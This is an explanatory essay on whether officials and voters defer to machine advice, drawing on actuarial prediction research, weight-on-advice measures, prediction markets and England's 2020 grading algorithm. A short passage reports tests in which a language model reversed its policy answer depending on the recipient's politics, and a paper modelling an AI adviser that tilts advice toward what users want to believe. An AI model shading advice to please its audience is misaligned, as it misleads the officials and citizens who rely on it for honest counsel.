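# Whether officials and citizens will accept machine advice on public decisions

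## Machine advice in government and two predictions about it

Machine advice is a recommendation, score, forecast or argument that software produces for a person making a decision. A parole board may see a prisoner's score, a cabinet may look at a forecast of infections, and a minister may ask a chatbot about pensions. In these cases, only the decision-maker has the legal power to decide. The decision-maker may be a minister, a legislator, a judge, a caseworker or, in an election, an ordinary citizen.

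Machine advice on public decisions has little effect, good or bad, unless officials and citizens follow it. People make two predictions about how they will respond. One is that decision-makers will never defer to a machine when they dislike its output. The other is that people who are used to consumer assistants will go on to use them for public decisions, such as how to vote or what a government should do.

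### Four kinds of machine adviser

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend. The sociologist Ernest Burgess developed an early one, which the Illinois State Board of Parole published in 1928. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes his method. Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, including the type of crime, the sentence, the man's age and his earlier offences, and counted how many of these facts experts considered favourable or unfavourable, giving each fact equal weight.

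Bail hearings pose a similar problem, since a judge has to guess whether a defendant will offend before trial. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, cites an estimate that the US prison population would be 40% smaller, with the same rate of reoffending, if an algorithm made the bail decisions. This estimate assumes that the algorithm has the final say. A judge who can override it might lose some of the gain or add to it.

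An optimisation program works out which allocation best serves a stated goal. The algorithm that graded British school pupils in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped their exams, was roughly of this type. Teachers sent in a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years, so it marked down strong pupils at schools with weak records. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and awarded the teachers' grades. According to Coyle, officials aimed to prevent grade inflation at each school, which conflicted with fairness to individual pupils, and nobody had stated the aim publicly beforehand.

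Forecasting and simulation models calculate the consequences of a set of assumptions. In *Will AI replace policymakers?*, Pérez-Ortiz cites the climate simulations behind two decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the epidemic models of the Covid-19 years, which governments needed because people find exponential growth hard to picture. A minister can use a simulation to compare the likely number of infections with and without school closures, but must still decide how many prevented infections would justify a term of lost schooling.

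A conversational assistant answers questions and gives advice in dialogue. Most now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The British government built one called Redbox, which summarised documents for civil servants and could format information as a Cabinet note. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that Redbox had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could get Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free.

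Some politicians use commercial chatbots directly. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, reports that Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister, admitted to asking ChatGPT for a second opinion on policy. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. He asks for two or three more ideas, thinks them over and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

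This makes assistants harder to study than risk scores. Researchers can compare a score on file with the ruling, but nobody has a record of what Wildberger would have thought without Claude. Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, argues that AI is changing how governments build their knowledge rather than transferring policy to machines. If that is right, AI has much of its influence before there is any recommendation to accept or refuse.

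### Who receives the advice

Ministers and other elected politicians have the widest authority. They can choose both the aim of a policy and the means, and they can often ignore advice without breaking any rule. They are also short of time, and AlgorithmWatch describes how tight deadlines and limited resources make a quick answer tempting in government. The public holds them accountable and expects reasons for what they do. A writer for The Next Web points out that voters can find out why a politician voted a certain way, but generally nobody can trace why a deep learning system gave a particular output. A minister who follows such a system therefore has to find other reasons for the decision or admit to having none.

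Judges, caseworkers and other officials decide about one person at a time, and many have a long queue of cases. The law sets their aim, at least on paper, and leaves them some discretion. They face checks that ministers mostly escape. A higher court can reverse a judge, and a caseworker's manager may ask why a decision departs from the software's score. These officials seldom choose the software themselves; their agency buys it.

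Each voter has a tiny share of the authority over a very large decision, and can spend weeks on the choice or no time at all. Because the ballot is secret, a voter who copied an AI assistant's answer would not have to explain the choice to anyone.

Evidence about one of these groups is weak evidence about another. A caseworker who follows a risk score, knowing that a manager will see the file, is in a very different position from a minister who receives an unwelcome forecast.

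### Statistical against clinical prediction

Psychologists were comparing expert judgment with statistical methods long before governments had chatbots. In 1954 Paul Meehl, of the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert looks over the facts of a case and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, later also called mechanical or actuarial prediction, an equation or table combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two. In all of them the statistical method did at least as well as the experts, after a correction changed the one result that had seemed to favor the clinicians to a tie.

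In one of these, the Illinois parole study, three prison psychiatrists judged the prospects of the same men. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided. Another early comparison, from 1943, tested college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades against those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They roughly matched the equation for women and did worse than it for men.

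Four decades later William Grove pooled 136 such studies. He counted one side as better only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, such as getting 60% of cases right rather than 50%. Grove and Meehl report that the formula did better in 64 studies, the human expert did better in 8, and the two were about level in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and their experience made little difference to the result.

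*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later reported the full analysis, which found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The count of 64 to 8 matches the end of each range most favorable to formulas. The advantage is therefore consistent but fairly modest, and many studies found none. Grove and Meehl add that formulas are generally cheaper, which they consider reason enough to prefer them when the two methods are about equally accurate.

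They wrote that most professionals still relied on their own judgment after 66 years of such results, which puzzled them. If trained clinicians would not defer to a formula with that record, cabinet ministers seem unlikely to.

The comparison has an important limit, because each of these studies had an outcome that could be checked later, such as whether a parolee broke the terms of his release or a firm went bankrupt. Much of what politicians decide can't be checked this way. Coyle observes in her Brookings essay that people can agree on sentencing guidelines while disagreeing about whether justice is for retribution or rehabilitation. An algorithm needs a precise objective, so it cannot leave that question open. A politician who rejects a program's output may be rejecting the objective somebody gave it, and Meehl's evidence gives no reason to call that a mistake.

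Machine advisers can now do far more than actuarial tables could. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that an AI tool he tried out on his government's pension bill made astonishing suggestions, down to specific wording. But a language model's advice can depend on who is going to read it, which was not true of Burgess's count, whatever its faults. In some of the tests that AlgorithmWatch published in 2026, naming a centre-right politician instead of a centre-left one as the recipient of a briefing reversed a model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported.

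### The two predictions

The prediction that decision-makers will never defer to a machine whose output they dislike is about their motives, and it allows that the machine may be right. On this view, a minister will cite the software when it supports the plan and find fault with it when it does not, and making the software more accurate would not change this behavior.

Published versions of the prediction tend to be milder. One reader of *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay that proposes AI tools to advise and monitor leaders, doubted that leaders would adopt them. The reader wrote that organisations rarely adopt even simple good habits at the top, such as putting probabilities on forecasts, so the main bottleneck is political and bureaucratic rather than technological. A US government executive, one of the unnamed experts in Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023),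 expected people to keep life-or-death decisions for themselves and to use machines as a source of evidence. Neither of them claimed "never". A single clear case of a minister giving way to an unwelcome forecast would disprove the prediction as worded, so it is more useful to ask how often that happens and under what conditions.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, argues for the opposite view in an interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*. He assumes an AI adviser whose judgment is demonstrably better than any human's and whose advice is public. A politician who goes against that advice looks much worse to voters if things go wrong, while one who follows it can cite it to defend a controversial decision. Shulman applies this to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid vaccines before testing was complete. He argues that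 risk-averse officials feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed and had no matching incentive to end the pandemic sooner, and that public advice from a trusted machine would have changed that balance. His argument doesn't require politicians to like the advice, but it assumes a lot about a divided electorate, because voters would have to agree on which adviser to trust.

*What Would Happen If We Let Robots Pick Our Next President* (Polonski, 2016) is an early source of the prediction about citizens. It imagined a day in 2020 on which a personal assistant chooses its owner's music, selects articles for the commute, then recommends a vote for the Democrats and offers to cast it. The owner taps "agree" and gets on with the day. The argument depends on this order, because the owner has already accepted the assistant's other choices by the time the vote comes up. Polonski had doubts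 about the scenario because he thought people were afraid of losing control of their assistants, and most would not risk their relationships and reputation for a small gain in productivity.

A research scientist among the Elon University respondents expressed the same idea more generally, saying that people who already use technology for many daily tasks may trust it more and come to depend on it more deeply. Another respondent expected people to keep formal control of their decisions but follow the machine anyway, because they had learned that its recommendations were usually very good. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* describes the canvassing as nonscientific and the sample as nonrandom, so these opinions show that some people make this prediction but are little evidence of whether it is true.

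Both sides face complications. In a 2020 survey that Pérez-Ortiz cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT's release, so a habit of consulting chatbots cannot explain this support. The companies that make the assistants can also limit the advice they give. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Google's Gemini declined to discuss whom to vote for, and Apple's Siri replied that only the user could decide, according to PhoneArena's *When it comes to the election, Siri, Alexa, and Gemini were outclassed*.

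The two predictions concern different people, so both can be true. Ministers might dismiss every unwelcome forecast while voters ask an assistant which party to choose. But if enough voters came to trust the same assistant, a minister who ignored it would have to explain why, which is the pressure Shulman has in mind.

People can also be wrong to accept machine advice or wrong to reject it. Automation bias is undue reliance on an automated system, and algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment even where the machine does at least as well. The clinicians who ignored better formulas made avoidable mistakes. The British government had good reason to drop its grading algorithm, even if it acted because of the uproar. A possible case of automation bias came in April 2025, when the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to follow a formula several chatbots gave when asked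 how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the connection, but if it is real, officials took the advice and left out the warnings.

Agreement between a politician and a machine can also be misleading if the machine tilts its advice towards what the politician would like to believe. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, models an AI adviser whose objective includes the user's perceived welfare as well as accuracy, which gives it an incentive to do this. A minister who relied on such an adviser would seldom get advice they disliked, so they could follow it for years without ever putting its judgment ahead of their own.

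## What deference means and how it is measured

Suppose a benefits agency's software marks a housing benefit claim as likely fraud, and the caseworker refers it to an investigator. The file shows that she did what the software recommended, but not why.

She may have suspected fraud before she looked at the screen, in which case she agreed with the software. Or the software may have shown her two payslips with the same serial number, and she checked them and changed her mind. This is persuasion, because the payslips would have convinced her just as well if a colleague had found them. If her office requires staff to refer every marked claim, she is obeying a rule, which she could do while thinking the software worthless. She may also have weighed the mark alongside the claimant's bank statements and her own impression from the interview.

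Or she may have checked the claim, found nothing wrong, and referred it anyway because the software is usually right. This is deference, which means following advice because of its source when one's own judgment pointed elsewhere. It differs from using the mark as an input only in degree, since a person can let a trusted source outweigh some or all of their own evidence.

Disagreeing with advice is also different from disliking it. A finance minister who expects a recession will dislike a forecast of one, but he can accept it without deferring because he already agrees with it. To test whether decision-makers ever defer to advice they dislike, a researcher would have to know what they expected and what they hoped for before they saw it.

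### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a stricter kind of deference. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. People normally weigh the reasons for and against an action, but in Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces some of this weighing. It gives a person a reason to act and a reason to set aside other considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager who assigns an employee a task. The employee should stop asking whether a different task would be more efficient, but can still object that the task is dangerous or immoral, because the manager's authority may not extend that far.

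Under Raz's main test, someone normally has authority over people who would do better by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. Doing better means acting more successfully on reasons that already apply to them, such as a duty to contribute a fair share to public services. Someone can meet this test for one person and one subject but not for others. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The encyclopedia's example is a man for whom government psychologists could choose better friends than he would. Voting may be another such matter.

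Software seems to pass Raz's test if a caseworker would make fewer mistakes by following it. Grove and Meehl's case for formulas rests on a similar comparison. But the software gives her advice rather than orders. The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised this problem for Raz with the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following the adviser's instructions. A client who ignores them may be foolish, but he isn't accountable to the adviser. Similarly, the caseworker is accountable to her manager and the courts, not to the software.

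The idea fits machines better if it is about what to believe. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out a view he calls AI preemptionism, in which the output of a reliably better system should replace the user's own reasons for a belief. The argument is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's judgment risks making the result less accurate.

Lange rejects this view, and one of his objections is that many AI systems give no reasons for their outputs. A patient who defers to a doctor can usually find out roughly how the doctor reached the diagnosis, but a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque program's answer no longer has any grounds for it that she understands. *Experts or Authorities?*, a 2024 article, similarly argues that accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires a relation to understanding.

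This objection is particularly serious for public decisions, because a claimant who loses her benefit will want to know what was wrong with her claim. It matters less when forecasting the number of claims next month, where people mostly want accuracy. Conversational assistants can give reasons when asked, which partly answers the objection, but an official still has to check whether the reasons are good.

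Lange's alternative is to add the machine's output to one's own reasons and give it a lot of weight. Users would follow a system with a proven record by default, but would hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has a proven record.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
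- The user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider.

The caseworker would be in the last situation if she knew that the claimant's employer had reissued its payslips by mistake.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how much people move towards advice. The participant who makes the decision is called the "judge", even when the study has nothing to do with courts. The judge makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, credit this design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995).

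In one experiment by Logg and her colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low, and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Everyone saw the same number, so the researchers could attribute any difference between the groups to the supposed source. Later experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation often use this method.

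The usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a finance minister first forecasts a deficit of 6.0% of national income. A program forecasts 4.0%, and the minister settles on 5.5%. He has moved 0.5 of the 2.0 percentage points between his first forecast and the program's, so his weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the program, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted its forecast.

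Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward another person's estimate, so a weight of 0.25 for a machine is not much lower. When the adviser is another person picked at random, the most accurate policy is generally to average the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5. The best weight for a machine with a better record than the judge would usually be higher. A minister who gives such a program 0.25 is therefore probably making a less accurate forecast than he could, but he may treat his human advisers the same way. To find out whether he discounts advice because it comes from a machine, a researcher has to test how he responds to the same advice from a person.

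The average weight in a group can also hide large differences. It is 0.25 if everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, and also if one person in four adopts the advice completely and the rest ignore it. In the second case, a government would have some ministers who defer entirely and a majority who never do.

Another problem is how researchers treat weights outside the range from 0 to 1. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight, and someone who overshoots it has a weight above 1. Logg and her colleagues followed earlier research in changing these values to 0 and 1 respectively. If the minister responded to the forecast of 4.0% by raising his own to 6.5%, his weight of −0.25 would be recorded as 0. This makes little difference for guesses about a photograph, but it would hide a hostile reaction to unwelcome political advice. The weight is also undefined when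 the first estimate already matches the advice, because the denominator is zero.

Giving advice little weight doesn't reveal a person's motive either. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, paid people to judge whether nonpolitical news headlines were accurate, with advice from other participants. Democrats gave less weight to accurate information from Republicans than to the same information from Democrats. If partisan dislike had led them to give up accuracy to avoid unpleasant advice, raising the stakes substantially should have reduced the bias, but it did not. The Democrats wrongly believed that their own side was better at the task, and they changed their minds substantially when feedback suggested that Republicans were competent. The advisers were human, so the study is not evidence about attitudes to machines, but a minister who discounts a program's forecast could likewise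 sincerely think the program forecasts badly.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Courts and welfare agencies often record the software's recommendation and the official's decision, but not what the official thought before seeing the recommendation. A researcher can use these records to calculate how often the decision matched the recommendation, but a match is weak evidence of deference because the official may already have held the same view.

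Suppose an official decides 100 cases, and her initial judgment matches the machine's recommendation in 90 of them. In the other 10, she follows the machine 5 times. Her final decisions match its recommendations in 95 cases, so the agreement rate is 95%. But she could defer only in the 10 cases where she initially disagreed, so her deference rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

A second official initially agrees with the machine in only 50 cases and follows it in 40 of the other 50. His agreement rate is 90%, lower than hers, but his deference rate is 80%. He is much more willing than she is to give up his own view, but anyone comparing their agreement rates would conclude that she relies on the machine more.

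*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures agreement and switching separately. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed their decision to match the advice. The study restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements, because the other cases don't clearly show whether the user relied on the system.

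Even the switch fraction can overstate deference. In some of the five cases, the official may have changed her mind because the software drew her attention to a document, which is persuasion rather than deference, or because she reread the file and noticed something herself. Asking for a first judgment may also change how people behave, since some will be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just written down. Override rates from courts and agencies have a more basic problem, because an official who overrides the software in 5% of cases may defer to it constantly or may independently agree with its advice in most cases.

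### When overriding the machine helps

Whether officials should defer more depends on how good their overrides are. This is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no decision, because an override is right exactly when the machine's output was wrong.

Suppose the machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and an official reverses 20 of its outputs. If 8 of those outputs were wrong and 12 were right, she fixes 8 mistakes and makes 12 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent. In general, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed outputs were wrong.

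The official in this example has some skill at spotting the machine's errors. The machine is wrong in 20% of all cases, but in 40% of the cases she reversed. If she had picked 20 cases at random, she would on average have fixed 4 errors and made 16, and accuracy would have fallen to 68%. But she is not skilled enough to justify this many overrides. She would do better to reverse only the cases where she is most confident, which resembles Raz's advice to depart from a rule only when it is clearly mistaken.

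Better software makes it harder for an official to raise accuracy by overriding it. If the machine were right in 95 of 100 cases, an official who reversed 20 outputs, including all 5 errors, would still lower accuracy to 85%. When there are more than two possible answers, the official also has to choose the right replacement for a wrong output.

This calculation treats every error as equally bad, but errors often differ in severity. At a bail hearing, detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a different harm from releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. If each of the 8 errors the official fixed was more than one and a half times as harmful as each of the 12 she introduced, her overrides did more good than harm even though they reduced accuracy.

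It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. For Britain's grading algorithm, that depended on whether preventing grade inflation mattered more than being fair to each pupil, which counting correct outputs cannot settle.

In other cases nobody finds out whether the machine was right. If a judge detains a defendant whom the software rated safe, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Researchers can check the opposite kind of override, in which a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated dangerous, much more easily because the court can see whether he offends.

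### Appropriate reliance

A deference rate doesn't show whether a person deferred in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers have to measure the two separately, because a person who accepts all advice never under-relies but over-relies whenever the advice is incorrect.

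Ten of the studies used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

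The example of the official who disagreed with the machine in 10 cases and followed it in 5 of them shows why both are useful. Suppose the machine was right in 6 of the 10 and she was right in the other 4. The table compares two ways she could have chosen the 5 cases in which she followed the machine.

| | Good choices | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the machine when it was right (6 cases) | 5 | 1 |
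| Followed the machine when it was wrong (4 cases) | 0 | 4 |
| Deference rate | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 83% | 17% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 0% |
| Correct final decisions out of 10 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose an official decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a machine that is right in 80 of them. She agrees with the machine from the start in 90 cases, and they are both right in 74 of those. In the other 10, the machine is right in six and she is right in four, so on her own she would have been right in 78 cases. If she switches to the machine's answer in five of those 10, her final agreement rate is 95%, whichever five she picks. Depending on which she picks, she could be right in as many as 83 cases, more than either she or the machine would get alone, or as few as 75, which is fewer than either.

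In another 16 cases, she and the machine made the same mistake. About half of the studies used an older measure that counts such cases as over-reliance because she accepted incorrect advice. But she had reached the wrong answer before she saw the advice, so these cases are not evidence that she trusts the machine too much. They still matter for the quality of the decisions, because a machine that makes the same mistakes as an official cannot correct them.

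Researchers have mostly tested these measures on people unlike public officials. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and that 7 simulated the AI system. These participants lack an official's training and don't have to defend their decisions to a manager or the public.

The measures also require knowing the right answer. A researcher can find out whether a payslip was forged, but not whether a government was right to raise the pension age. In the second kind of case, a researcher can still ask whether a minister had good grounds at the time for following or rejecting the advice. Lange's four situations help because an outsider can check whether the program was working outside its tested area, or whether an equally reliable forecaster disagreed, without knowing how the policy turned out.

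## The argument that decision-makers will reject machine advice they dislike

The prediction that decision-makers will never defer to a machine whose output they dislike rests on four premises:

1. The decision-maker keeps the final say.
2. Some of the machine's outputs will conflict with what the decision-maker wants.
3. Rejecting the machine costs the decision-maker less than accepting the unwelcome result.
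4. Nobody can compel the decision-maker to accept it.

Someone with the final say can still be forced into a decision. A health minister may be the only person with the legal power to close a hospital, but the prime minister can dismiss her if she refuses, and the finance ministry can cut her budget until she has to close something.

The most doubtful part of the argument is its comparison of losses. A decision-maker rejects an unwelcome recommendation when accepting it would bring a greater loss than rejecting it. The claim that decision-makers "never" accept such advice is right only if accepting it would bring the greater loss every time, even when the dislike is mild or when rejecting the advice would end a career.

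A weaker claim is that people are less likely to accept advice they dislike. Suppose a minister receives equally good recommendations, likes half of them, and accepts 90% of those she likes and 60% of those she dislikes. The weaker claim is true of her, but the strong claim that decision-makers will reject advice they dislike is false, because she accepts most of it.

How much a minister loses by rejecting machine advice depends heavily on who else knows about it. The loss is small if the advice is secret, and larger if, as in Shulman's argument, voters trust the machine and can see that the minister ignored it. Fear of blame can make the minister even more reluctant to reject the advice. The minister may also be able to avoid both this loss and the disliked policy by having someone change the program's settings until it recommends something else.

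### Reasons for disliking an output

Suppose a program advises the health minister on which hospitals to close, and one of the ten it lists is in her constituency. It estimates that closing this hospital would save £30 million a year and that longer journeys would do patients £12 million worth of harm, for a net gain of £18 million.

The minister might think the program has the wrong goal. If she believes longer journeys should count for three times as much, she will put the harm at £36 million and want to keep the hospital open. She might think the program is inaccurate, perhaps because its population forecast leaves out 4,000 new homes nearby. Or she might expect to lose her seat if the hospital closes. Only the last reason is self-serving, and a conscientious minister could reject the advice for either of the others.

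She is unlikely to admit that she is worried about her seat, so the public will probably hear about journey times or population whatever her motive is. But an outsider can check whether she applies her objection consistently. If journeys count triple for her hospital, they should count triple for the other nine, which might save four of those as well. If she spares only her own, her stated reason is probably not the real one. Her staff can also correct a population forecast she objects to and run the program again. If her hospital is still on the list and she then finds another fault, her objections start to look like excuses. Experiments can test more cleanly whether people reject advice because they dislike it, by giving them advice of equal quality and varying only whether it is welcome.

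Even if the health minister rejects the advice because she wants to keep her seat, she is also representing her voters, who would lose their hospital. Representing them is part of her job, and wanting to keep her seat is one reason she listens to them. But the other nine towns are at a disadvantage because none of their MPs is the health minister.

### Binding the decision-maker in advance

People who expect to be tempted to reject good advice can try to commit to following it before they know what it will be. The economist Milton Friedman wanted something like this for monetary policy. For years he urged the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to increase the money supply by a steady 3% a year. In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that this would have entirely avoided the inflation of the previous 20 years.

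Friedman also had an explanation for why the Fed had not done it. Under his rule the Fed would be "a modest accounting agency" with a mechanical job, and people might notice that a computer could replace it. Nobody would then name its chairman as the second most important person in the country. Friedman thought that the officials, like everyone else, could easily persuade themselves that a policy against their own interests was bad for the country, and he didn't accuse them of bad faith.

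Congress tried a milder constraint in 1975, with a resolution requiring the Fed to state its monetary targets a year in advance. According to Friedman, the Fed made the resolution useless in two ways. It created several definitions of money, so that it could shift from one to another. It also allowed "base drift", which means measuring each new target from the money supply's actual level, even after a miss. Suppose the money supply starts at 100 and the target is 3% growth a year, but the supply grows by 8% in the first year. Two years of growth on the original path would take it to about 106, so the central bank would have to shrink it slightly in the second year. With base drift, the new target is 3% growth from 108, or about 111, and nobody corrects the overshoot. A central bank can overshoot this way every year without openly rejecting its targets.

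The Fed also had reasons to reject Friedman's rule on its merits. *Milton Friedman’s Dumb Rule* (2013), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that the rule would not have eliminated discretion. Someone has to decide which deposits the rule covers, and it stops working if people can move their savings into deposits it leaves out.

Friedman had trouble with a similar problem. New interest-paying accounts had led people to hold more money, and he adjusted his figures to allow for this. He then forecast that inflation would reach 6% to 8% by the end of 1984 and about 10% in 1985. Inflation stayed near 4% in both years. So even if the Fed's officials disliked the rule for selfish reasons, they may have been right to reject it.

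Central bankers still resist mechanical rules. In 2015 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, opposed a bill that would have made the Fed publish a formula for setting interest rates, even though the Fed could have departed from the formula if it explained why. Friedman had given up on persuading them long before. By 1984 his ideal was to abolish the Fed and freeze the supply of banknotes and bank reserves, with a constitutional amendment to enforce the freeze. Reason's *Abolish the Fed* quotes a 1995 interview in which he said that it would be preferable to replace the Fed with a money-growth rule, but that there was "no chance at all of it happening".

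American politicians committed themselves in advance to a process for closing military bases. After the Cold War, many members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but they fought to keep the ones in their own districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission reviewed the Pentagon's proposed closures and produced a list, which the president could approve or reject only as a whole. If the president approved it, the list took effect unless Congress voted down all of it. Congress did not vote down any of the four lists between 1991 and 2005, although each included bases that some members badly wanted to keep.

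The commissioners were people, but a legislature could treat a program's list the same way. The health minister's colleagues, for example, could agree to accept or reject all ten hospital closures together. The base-closure law is a good counterexample to the premise that nobody can compel acceptance, because the legislators compelled themselves. It helped that they passed the law before they knew which bases would be listed. But such a commitment lasts only as long as politicians want it to. After 2005 the Pentagon asked several times for another list of closures, and Congress refused.

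### Hanson on prediction markets

Managers can also avoid unwelcome advice by never asking for it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has spent decades promoting prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices show how likely the traders think those events are. For example, a price of $3 for a contract that pays $10 if a project finishes on time implies about a 30% chance that it will. A manager who receives this forecast has much the same choice as one who receives a forecast from a machine, although it comes from people's bets rather than a statistical model.

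In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Hanson writes that when he tries to sell prediction markets to firms, they usually don't doubt that the forecasts are cheap and more accurate, but they usually aren't interested. He argues that this is because managers need other things more than accuracy. A manager with a large project has to hold together a coalition of supporters, and a late forecast of failure could break it up. She may also want her staff to believe that success is possible but uncertain, so that they work harder, and an accurate estimate could weaken that belief.

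A manager whose project fails is safer if there is no record that respected people doubted it. In *Fail Faster*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that her bosses tend to accept the excuse of bad luck because they want to avoid responsibility too. If he is right, studies of how often officials override machine advice will miss much of the resistance, because some managers make sure there is no advice to override.

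Schwarz reports in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that Prophit, the earlier of Google's two internal prediction markets, gave the company a very low chance of hiring a senior executive on time. Google had set that goal for six quarters in a row. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing". The executives then made some hard decisions and completed the hire on time.

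These leaders acted on a forecast they disliked, but the warning helped them make the hire they wanted. A harder test would have been whether they cancelled their favourite product after the market predicted it would fail.

Schwarz, who built the second market, had also tried a prototype at Waymo, the self-driving car company. A vice-president there told him that his safety forecasts would help spread information between divisions, but that the vice-president's own division wanted to restrict it. At Google, most managers who forecast the company's need for data centres accepted that a market would make their forecasts more accurate. But they had little to gain from accuracy, because hundreds of people depended on the forecasts and the managers' incentives were to make the process transparent and easy to adjust.

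Schwarz puts much of the blame on himself for not working out what managers needed. His market was forecasting Google's own progress on language models when ChatGPT came out, and he thinks executives would have preferred forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft.

Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) offers a less cynical explanation. Information is valuable only if it improves a decision, and the improvement may be worth less than the cost of running the market. Companies readily buy statistical forecasts of sales and supply chains, even though some of these could also embarrass a manager, so cost and usefulness probably explain much of their reluctance to use prediction markets. Hanson's explanation is most convincing where a forecast would leave a record of a particular person's mistake.

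Some people object to the source of a forecast before they have seen any forecasts. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalls a 2003 plan for a market on geopolitical events in the Middle East. A main complaint was that the government already paid prestigious intelligence researchers to do this work. Critics stopped the project before trading began, so they can't have been reacting to an unwelcome forecast from the market.

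### Three reversals

England's grading algorithm had wide support before anyone saw its results. Roger Taylor, chair of the exam regulator Ofqual, told MPs that 89% of respondents to a consultation had agreed with its aims and that all the teaching unions had supported the approach (*Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*). Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had said that using teachers' assessments instead "degrades every single exam result" (Lough, 2020, *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*).

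The regulator, Ofqual, also knew of a weakness before the A-level results came out on 13 August. A week earlier, in *Fairness in awarding* (2020), it told schools they could appeal if they were concerned about very able pupils whose expected results were out of line with the school's past results.

Pupils, parents and teachers protested when they saw the grades. Simon Jupp, a Conservative MP, passed his constituents' complaints on to ministers. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland gave up their own models first, and Taylor announced on 17 August 2020 that England would do the same. The next day, Williamson (2020) said the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

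Some critics objected to what the machine was designed to achieve. NSEAD, a society for art and design teachers, complained in *Exam standardisation model revoked for all UK students* that the arrangements had put "national standards" above the interests of young people. Others objected to how officials had used the machine. Jupp, for example, said that Ofqual had failed to explain how it assigned grades.

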